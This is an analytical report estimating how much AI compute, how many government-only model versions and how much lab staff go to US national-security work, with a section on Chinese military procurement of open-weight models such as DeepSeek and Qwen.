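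### The 2027 budget request

The budget request suggests that scientific AI will grow faster than weapons computing. The administration asked for $1.97 billion for AI at the Department of Energy in fiscal year 2027, up 122%, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept. of Energy Budget Request*. Of this, $1.2 billion would go to a new office for AI and quantum computing. Nuclear Engineering International reports the same amount for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, so the two figures probably refer to the same money.

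Livermore's budget for weapons computing, by contrast, is falling. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026) show a drop from $297 million to $238 million, followed by a request for $233 million for fiscal 2027. The agency that runs the weapons laboratories would get 12% more overall. Spending normally falls after a large machine is delivered, and El Capitan was finished recently.

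OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Livermore's request is 0.5% of that, and the Energy Department's whole AI request is 4%, although both requests also cover research and staff.

### Defence and intelligence machines

The Defense Department's own computers add little to the documented total. Its supercomputing programme for military researchers relies mostly on ordinary processors and has relatively few AI chips. The military gets most of its access to frontier models through commercial clouds.

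Intelligence agencies may own much more computing power than they disclose. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the National Security Agency with high-performance computing. The company did not publish a chip count, but the price gives a rough limit. Epoch estimates that an H100-equivalent cost about $1.95 an hour to rent in 2024, or $17,000 a year. At that price, the contract's average of $200 million a year would pay for about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

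The NSA's data centre in Utah gives a larger upper limit. News reports put its power supply at 65 megawatts. Epoch's figures for a typical mix of recent Nvidia chips imply about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the centre could power about 61,000 if all its electricity went to these chips. The true number must be much lower, because the agency built the centre largely to store data and cooling uses some of the electricity.

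Reserved cloud capacity is harder to estimate. The military's and intelligence agencies' main cloud contracts are worth roughly $0.3 billion to $2.3 billion a year. If agencies spent the full $2.3 billion on AI chips at $1.95 per chip-hour, they could rent about 135,000 H100-equivalents all year. The real number is probably a small fraction of this, because agencies spend most of the money on storage and ordinary computing, and secure facilities cost more than normal ones.

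Government computing capacity could grow quickly. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts. With 2025 chips, that much power would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, ten times the documented capacity of government machines now running. Amazon said it would start construction in 2026, so little of this capacity can be in use yet.

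### The totals for labs and the world

The newest lab-by-lab estimates are for the end of 2025. The last column compares them with the 125,000 H100-equivalents in running government machines.

| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Government machines relative to lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8% |
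| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 13% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 20% |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable of the three largest. OpenAI disclosed using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6% of the first figure.

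The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests several explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Amazon's Project Rainier offers some independent support for the estimate. Its Indiana campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

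The government percentages are too high because they compare machines running in late 2026 with lab totals from a year earlier. OpenAI's power use tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its compute spending was due to triple in 2026. If its compute also tripled, to 5.2 million, the government machines would equal 2.4% of OpenAI's compute instead of 7%.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that 16 million of these were running. The five labs in the table used about 6.1 million, or 38% of those running. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

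These totals cover government use of the labs' models inconsistently. Epoch's method includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude, because Anthropic pays for them, but probably excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to run the OpenAI models it sells. If an agency uses Claude on Amazon's secret cloud and GPT on Microsoft's, the chips running Claude should count toward Anthropic's total, but the chips running GPT probably wouldn't count toward OpenAI's.

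### A lower and an upper bound

The lower bound counts only documented machines at the weapons laboratories, because no published defence machine is large enough to change the total. It divides their compute by 50 million H100-equivalents, a high estimate of the world total in late 2026 that would require it to roughly triple during the year. The other rows use the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

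| What counts | H100-equivalents | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories and defence machines | 51,300 | 50 million | 0.1% |
| All documented government machines running | 125,000 | 16 million | 0.8% |
| The same, plus Equinox and 75,000 for secret machines | 225,000 | 16 million | 1.4% |
| The same, plus rented government cloud | 360,000 | 16 million | 2.3% |

The allowance of 75,000 for secret machines combines the estimates from the NSA's contract and its Utah data centre. There could be other secret sites, so 1.4% is an upper bound only if these two account for most of the hidden capacity. Agencies would need another 575,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 600 megawatts, to bring the government's own machines to 5% of the world total.

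The upper bound overstates national-security work, because Aurora and Frontier mostly serve civilian scientists and the cloud figure assumes that agencies rent only AI chips. Even by this measure, the US government owns or rents a very small share of the world's AI compute.

### How governments lost their lead

Governments and universities had a much larger share of AI compute before companies began building huge AI clusters. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim collected public information on 500 AI supercomputers around the world operating between 2019 and March 2025. They classified each system's owner as public, private or mixed, then added up each group's theoretical performance. The private share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and the public share fell below 20%.

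The government share of compute fell so steeply because companies built new machines, rather than because governments closed theirs. El Capitan was the largest public system when the study ended, and had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Nine months later, El Capitan was 9% of the size of Anthropic's Indiana campus.

The public share of almost 20% was probably too high even then. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of global AI supercomputer performance, and laboratories tend to publicise their machines, while companies often don't disclose theirs. The 20% figure also included governments and universities worldwide, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.8% for documented US government machines. Epoch's newer totals are based on chip sales, so they include many unannounced clusters.

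### Why the government doesn't need to own many chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them, mostly from cloud companies, and a government can do the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore warns that its data track ownership rather than use.

The number of chips a government needs depends mainly on whether it wants to train a model or only run one. In training, thousands of chips each work on part of the data and must combine their results before starting the next step, often within seconds. A slow connection leaves all of them idle, so a lab wants many chips close together on a very fast network. Ten thousand chips scattered across fifty bases would be nearly useless for training a frontier model in the usual way.

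Running a finished model is much easier to divide up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about one terabyte. A single Lux node has 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the model and some working space. Lux's 500 nodes could therefore run 500 copies that wouldn't need to communicate with each other. An agency could put one node in a secure building and give its analysts a frontier model without any connection to the lab.

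GenAI.mil shows how little hardware a government AI service can need. Its users generated an estimated 1.7 billion tokens a day up to May, or about 20,000 a second. If one H100-equivalent can process 1,000 tokens a second for a large model, 20 could handle the average load. Using 200 to allow for busy hours and breakdowns would take only 0.01% of OpenAI's fleet.

This makes the Pentagon's shortage of capacity look odd. Use may have grown far beyond the average up to May, or the Pentagon may have plenty of chips available in principle but few in data centres approved for its data. Heavy use of agents would create a real shortage. If 100,000 people ran agents for hours a day and used a trillion tokens between them, they would need about 116,000 H100-equivalents by the same calculation, nearly as many as all seven running machines in the table combined.

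The government is much less independent in training. Epoch notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once the size of the one for GPT-4, a model from 2023. El Capitan, with 44,100, could do one or two if Livermore stopped its weapons work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative ASCR* includes a goal to "build frontier models for science and energy". Solstice would make that goal more realistic.

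For now, the department relies on partnerships. In December 2025 it named 24 organisations as partners in the Genesis Mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and AMD. The chip makers supply and sometimes help pay for machines, while the AI labs offer models and technical help. Scientists can use many of these models on the labs' ordinary cloud capacity, so a partnership can greatly increase the government's access to AI without increasing the number of chips it owns. Argonne also runs an inference service that gives researchers access to language models on the laboratory's own computers.

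### Finding undisclosed capacity

A large training cluster would be hard to keep secret because of its electricity use. At 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a cluster of 100,000 needs about 106 megawatts, plus more for cooling. A site that size normally needs a substation and high-voltage lines, and the utility may have to file plans with state regulators. On-site gas turbines would avoid some of the filings, but they need fuel pipelines and give off heat that infrared satellites can detect.

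Satellite images can show a data centre months before it opens. Analysts estimate its power use by counting the cooling units and generators outside, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips. They can't see whether the building contains AI chips or storage, and confusing the two could matter a great deal in Utah. They also can't see who the customer is. A 50-megawatt section for an intelligence agency inside a one-gigawatt commercial campus would look like the rest of the campus.

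Procurement notices can identify the customer, as in the NSA's contract with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, but agencies can classify their purchases or buy through a cloud company. Government spending also understates the size of machines built through partnerships such as the one behind Lux, where AMD paid part of the cost.

Sales figures are too imprecise to show whether the American government has a secret stock of chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, the five biggest cloud companies own all but about 5.8 million. Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and other governments own most of the rest. A secret American stock of 75,000 would be 1.3% of that 5.8 million, well within the error of the estimates.

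All these methods work best for large training clusters. The 200 H100-equivalents that could have served GenAI.mil in its first months would need about 0.2 megawatts, no more than a large office building uses. A secret AI service of the same size could fit in a room on any military base.

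## Model versions and staff set aside for government work

An agency needs only a few chips to run a model. That model may be the one the public uses or a version that nobody else can get. Outside researchers can't test a government-only version for dangerous abilities or odd behaviour, as they can a public model.

All four labs have offered products labelled for government use since 2025. Some are probably the public model running on different computers.

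### How a government version can differ from the public one

The smallest difference is the host, the computer that runs the model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes a product that lets agencies use OpenAI's ordinary frontier models from their own Microsoft cloud accounts. ChatGPT Mil also runs in a government cloud. The Pentagon approved it for unclassified work in August 2026, according to Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without an outside connection. The Pentagon approved that system for secret data in May 2025, and it already had a top-secret accreditation, according to Kelly, the Google vice president. A separate host keeps an agency's data away from everyone else's, but the model can be identical to the public one.

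A lab can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It might, for example, tell the model that its users are allowed to read classified reports. Writing a system prompt takes very little time and doesn't require training the model. Outsiders can't inspect a prompt on a classified network.

Labs train models to decline certain requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for forbidden content. A lab can loosen either safeguard. Under its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures and runs the classifiers itself. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites The Information. Fortune (2026) quotes a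 Google DeepMind researcher who complained that Google can't veto particular uses. If these accounts are right, the government can have Google make the classified Gemini more permissive than the public one, but it needs OpenAI's consent to loosen that company's safeguards.

Claude Gov is the best-documented example of a model that behaves differently for government users. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four differences from the public Claude: fewer refusals when working with classified material, a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, more skill in languages and dialects important to national security, and better analysis of cybersecurity data. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made these changes. Further training can change a model the most, and better command of a dialect would normally require it, but a lab could reduce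 refusals with a prompt or a filter. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its other models.

A person familiar with Claude Gov said it can run in top-secret environments (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to supply custom models to national-security customers. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for about three months before Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, so a count made that May from public announcements would have missed them.

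Much less is known about the other labs' custom models. OpenAI has offered them for national security "on a limited basis" since June 2025, and xAI (2025) made a similar offer, which also covered "critical science", a month later. Neither company said in its announcement whether an agency had bought one. xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems before OpenAI made its own deal in February 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

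Some government products are mainly packages. Futurum Group's *Google Public Sector Launches a New Era of Mission Ready AI* (2025) describes Gemini for Government as a bundle of Gemini models, agents, search, data connectors and the research tool NotebookLM. Basenor's *Pentagon Deploys xAI's Grok for Government to 1.7M Users* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, reports that the Grok product on GenAI.mil comes through Starshield, SpaceX's government branch.

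| Lab | Version or deployment | Date | Known difference from the public model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov | In use from March 2025, announced in June | Fewer refusals, added skills | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov | January 2025 | Separate host | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Custom national-security models | Offered from June 2025 | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Models for classified networks | Agreed in February 2026 | Separate host, classifiers run by OpenAI | OpenAI |
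| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil | August 2026 | Separate host | Defense One |
| Google | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Approved for secret data in May 2025 | Separate host | Kelly |
| Google | Gemini for Government | 2025 | Bundle of products | Futurum Group |
| Google | Gemini for classified work | Agreed in April 2026 | Safety settings adjustable at the government's request | Axios |
| xAI | Custom Grok models | Offered from July 2025 | Not disclosed | xAI |
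| xAI | Grok for classified systems | Agreed by February 2026 | Not disclosed | Engadget |
| xAI | Grok for Government | August 2026 | Separate host | Basenor |

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks on 1 May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not among them. Some reports list only seven because the Pentagon added Oracle later the same day, as Breaking Defense noted.

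The agreements cover two security levels. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 is for more highly classified work.

The eight companies that signed agreements do not necessarily each supply a government-only model. The notice calls them all "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are important to the Pentagon largely because they run data centres that can host other companies' models. Nvidia supplies chips as well as models that anyone can download. The notice doesn't name any models or give deployment dates, so it doesn't establish what was running on the networks that day.

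Claude may have been present despite Anthropic's absence. Anthropic had reached classified networks through Palantir, and the Pentagon was still moving work off Claude in June.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One of the documents The Intercept obtained suggests the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology that would rarely refuse a request. The document, labelled P00003, updates OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement and includes a request for "minimal refusal rates". The government redacted most of it.

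OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the released files had been mixed up with the signed contract.

One reason to doubt their account is that the government's lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, although that confirmation was later withdrawn. Another is that both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. But a draft and a final contract can have the same number, so the signatures don't prove that the clause is in the final contract. The government could settle the question by releasing the final text without redacting the section where the clause would appear.

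OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so nobody disputes that the department asked for it. The evidence that OpenAI agreed to it is much weaker. Three weeks after the February signatures, OpenAI said it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

A lower refusal rate can have an innocent purpose. A public chatbot may refuse to summarise a captured bomb-making manual for an analyst whose job is to read it. Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified material. A demand for minimal refusals on every subject would go much further, and the redactions make it hard to tell how far the Pentagon's request went.

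### Counting versions and weighting them by compute

Anthropic is the easiest lab to count versions for because Claude Gov is clearly a government-only product. The company released seven models to the public in 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and at least five more in 2026 (including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2), for a total of at least 12.

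The numerator is harder, because Anthropic calls Claude Gov a "set" of models without giving a number. A set has at least two members:

version share = 2 / (12 + 2) = 14%

If Anthropic had instead made a government copy of every public model, the share would be 12 out of 24, or 50%. A longer list of public releases would lower the 14%. This count excludes the earlier preview of Mythos because it was neither public nor government-only. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, many of them private companies.

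Either percentage would be a very misleading measure of how much of Anthropic's work is for the government. A simple count of versions gives a tuned copy made in days the same weight as a new base model, which may take months and a large part of a lab's computing capacity. It also misses heavy government use of ordinary models. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff. If they use the public model, this adds nothing to the count.

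Weighting each version by the computation that went into it would correct for the low cost of copies:

compute-weighted version share = extra training compute for government-only versions / training compute for all versions

The numerator includes only the training a lab does after the government version splits off from the public model. Hosting the model separately or changing its system prompt adds zero, while a model trained from scratch for an intelligence agency counts in full. The denominator includes each public model's training once, even if several versions share it.

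Labs don't publish the necessary figures, so this example uses illustrative round numbers. Suppose four of Anthropic's 12 public models were new base models that used 100 units of compute each, and the other eight were updates that used 10 units each. Suppose also that a government copy uses one unit. The public models would then have used 480 units in total.

| Government-only versions | Simple count | Weighted by compute |
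|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 50% | 2.4% |

If a government copy took 10 units instead of one, the weighted shares would be 4% and 20%. The number of units needed to tune a copy therefore matters more than the exact number of versions, and a lab could make the estimate much better by disclosing the tuning figure alone.

The weighted share is still a poor measure of what a version can do. Training a model to stop refusing certain requests takes very little compute compared with building it, but could matter more to the public than a large update that improves the model's prose. A list of the versions and what changed in each would be more useful for oversight than either percentage.

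### Public models that the government tests before release

The government also sees many public models before anyone else does. These should be counted separately, because labs make them for the general market and the government only examines them.

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations up to that date, some on models not yet released.

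Forty evaluations could cover far fewer than 40 models, because CAISI may test one model several times. The agreements also allow tests after release, and the announcement doesn't specify how many of the 40 took place before release.

News reports identify only a few of the models. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) names two from July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, that the government worked on or received before their release. She also describes the government's work with Anthropic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but that came after export controls had taken both off the market. That makes two documented models for summer 2026, or four counting the two that the government reviewed before they returned to sale. The true number is probably higher, since all the major American labs now have testing agreements.

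Developers also frequently give CAISI temporary, non-public versions of their models for testing, with safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. It makes more sense to leave these copies out of the count of government-only versions, because the government uses them to examine the models rather than to do its own work. If they were included, and Anthropic had supplied one for each of its 12 public models, its version share would rise from 14% to 54%.

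Whether testing counts as national-security work depends on who runs it. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which falls outside the narrow definition, although specialists from across the government can take part in its evaluations and the agreements allow classified tests. President Trump's order of 2 June gave intelligence officials a larger role. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models".

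Under the order's voluntary process, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from public release as news reports often suggest, so the government could have a model for more than 30 days before the public does. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

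The government was supposed to turn this outline into a detailed framework by 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government had met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini's sources called it a draft, and she could not establish whether it was final. Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

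Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for details under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement.

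Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a lab could otherwise train its models to pass them and a hostile state could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. But that doesn't justify hiding which models were tested or what happens when one does badly. Outsiders need that information to count the tested models properly and to tell whether the government changed a model, delayed it or simply looked at it.

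Allied governments may not get the same access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### Engineers inside the military

Staff are harder to count than models, but the released contracts contain one specific staffing commitment. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use the system. The Intercept quotes a clause that allows OpenAI to send these engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct US military operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.

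The doubts about drafts among the released papers matter less here, because OpenAI published a similar commitment the next day. It promised "forward-deployed" engineers with security clearances, who would work alongside the customer. It also said that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop", and presented this as one way to make sure the military kept to OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

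It isn't clear what these employees can do if they see a use that breaks the limits. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts when it published.

Neither OpenAI's statement nor The Intercept's account says how many engineers were involved. As a rough estimate, two engineers at each of the 11 US combatant commands would be 22 people, or 0.4% of the staff of a lab with 5,000 employees. Ten at each would be 110, or 2.2%. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per engineer per year, the smaller team would cost $11 million a year, more than five times the $2 million recorded under OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI may have sent only a few people, paid for them itself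 or received money that the public entry doesn't show.

### Three ways to estimate the staff share

The most direct measure of the staff a lab sets aside for defence and intelligence work is the headcount of its government team. Its main fault is that it can be too high, because these teams also serve civilian agencies. OpenAI's government programme includes NASA, the Treasury and the National Institutes of Health, and xAI's covers state and local governments. Even a promise of engineers may not involve defence work. In 2025 xAI agreed to make engineers available to federal agencies generally, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. The headcount can also be too low, because a researcher who spends a month adapting a model for an intelligence agency may belong to another team.

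Another approach is to search professional profiles, biographies and conference programmes for employees who say they hold a clearance. This finds people who joined from the military or the intelligence agencies, but many cleared people don't mention their clearance, and some profiles are out of date. A former officer may also have joined a lab to work on a consumer product.

Job advertisements that require a security clearance are easier to collect regularly. An analyst can save a lab's vacancies on the same day each month, remove duplicates and divide the number that require a clearance by the total. If a lab has 400 vacancies and 12 require a clearance, the share is 3%.

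That 3% would probably overstate the share of new employees who do cleared work. Few applicants already have a clearance and getting one takes time, so vacancies for cleared jobs tend to stay open longer. If the lab takes nine months to fill a cleared job and three months to fill any other, it hires about 1.3 people a month for cleared jobs and 129 for the rest, so cleared jobs make up 1% of hires, a third of their share of vacancies.

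The count may also include cleared jobs that have nothing to do with government customers, since labs hire former intelligence officers to protect their own secrets from spies. It can miss staff when a lab moves existing employees to government work without advertising, or fills several posts from one advertisement. Some advertisements require an active clearance, while others ask for the ability to obtain one or mention it only as an advantage. If half of the 12 vacancies list a clearance only as an advantage, the strict count falls from 3% to 1.5%.

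Most of these errors should stay fairly stable from month to month, so the measure tracks changes in the staff share better than it estimates the share itself. If cleared vacancies rose from 12 to 60 while total vacancies stayed at 400, the lab would almost certainly be expanding its classified work, though the true staff share would remain uncertain.

All three measures exclude people who work for other companies. Engineers at Palantir and Amazon, for example, presumably did much of the work to get Claude onto classified networks. A lab that sells through such partners can have many military users with only a small government team of its own. OpenAI has agreed to send its own engineers, so its staff share could rise even if military use of its models does not.

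## Chinese military purchases of commercial AI models

Chinese AI companies have published much less about defence work than American labs, which have announced some of theirs and disclosed more in court. DeepSeek, which makes the R1 model, is private and publishes no accounts. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trades on the New York Stock Exchange, but its accounts don't report military sales separately. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is a better source because it posts many of its planned purchases online so that companies can bid.

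### The contract awards of 2023 and 2024

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract and usually gives the price. The researchers searched for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm", then checked the results with a longer keyword list and with an OpenAI model. When the two checks disagreed, a person decided.

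The notices named 1,560 winners. The study looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, after adding subsidiaries' contracts to those of their parent organisations.

| Group | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
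| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The figure of about 410 is an estimate based on the state companies' total and average contract values. These companies received 63% of the disclosed money in the table, and China Electronics Technology Group led them with 90 contracts. Almost half of the research contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close defence ties, but civilian universities such as Tsinghua also won some.

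Two-thirds of the companies in the last row were founded after 2010. The study relied on what these companies reported about their own ownership, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many have indirect or hidden state ties.

Most of these contracts were probably not for language models. The study's definition of AI includes drones, virtual reality and data collection. iFlytek Digital, the leading company without reported state ownership, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Chengdu JOUAV won 12, mostly for drones and related equipment.

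The number of awards was already growing before DeepSeek became famous. It rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% (the study gives 16%). The comparison leaves out the first four months of each year because some notices from early 2023 are missing.

CSET's follow-up study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system. The requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check its examples.

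### Tenders that name DeepSeek and Qwen

The evidence about particular language models comes mainly from 2025 and 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. Two US House committees published further examples in November, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026).

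| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for cyberattacks | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing and flight-path analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
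| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command system | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |

IANS also describes a notice for a cyber range dated 10 July, but gives no year. The range was to use DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases CSET quotes from the March 2025 notice. Both notices may be for the same project, in which case counting them separately would overstate demand.

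There is no complete count of the tenders that name each model. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The same month, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Washington think tank Jamestown Foundation, reported dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Several of the later notices mention Qwen alongside DeepSeek, so the twelve-to-one ratio may be out of date.

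The CSET collection contains more than 9,000 of the military's AI requests from a two-year period, or about 2,250 every six months. If the PLA kept publishing requests at that rate, and "dozens" means between 24 and 99, DeepSeek appeared in roughly 1% to 4% of them. The true share could be lower, because Jamestown may have counted awards as well as requests, and the total number of requests was probably growing.

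Tenders are good evidence of what the military wants but weak evidence of what it uses. Reuters also found patents and research papers on military uses of DeepSeek, including a patent filing from Beihang University on drone swarms. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this claim or establish that all the products in the documents existed. The security company Recorded Future (2025) warns that developers and sellers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work.

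Some military researchers are sceptical. Jamestown cites experts at a PLA academy who consider R1 too large for small drones. It also reports complaints that another DeepSeek model, V3, reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

The clearest account of actual use comes from a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs fighter jets. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, according to Jamestown. The institute belongs to a state-owned aircraft maker, so its work would count under the broad definition of national security but not the narrow one.

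### Why open weights break the revenue measure

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, but most Chinese labs publish theirs (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). An army can download a published model, copy it to an isolated network and use it for years without paying the developer, which may never find out.

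American companies already use Chinese models in this way. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one.

Suppose a PLA unit pays a contractor $250,000 to install a free download of DeepSeek for 1,000 analysts and spends another $500,000 on servers. DeepSeek earns nothing from this, so the national-security share of its revenue doesn't change, even if the analysts use the model all day. Full access to DeepSeek's accounts wouldn't reveal this use, whereas a secret contract for Claude would still count towards Anthropic's total revenue.

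Open weights also distort the other measures:

- **Users:** Qwen had more than 700 million downloads by April 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). But one person can download a model many times, and an army can copy a single download to hundreds of machines.
- **Compute:** The model runs on the army's chips or on rented ones, so an analyst who counts only the developer's chips will miss the military's use.
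- **Model versions:** Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The PLA has no reason to publish its own versions there. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also points out that someone can adapt a model, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing its origin.

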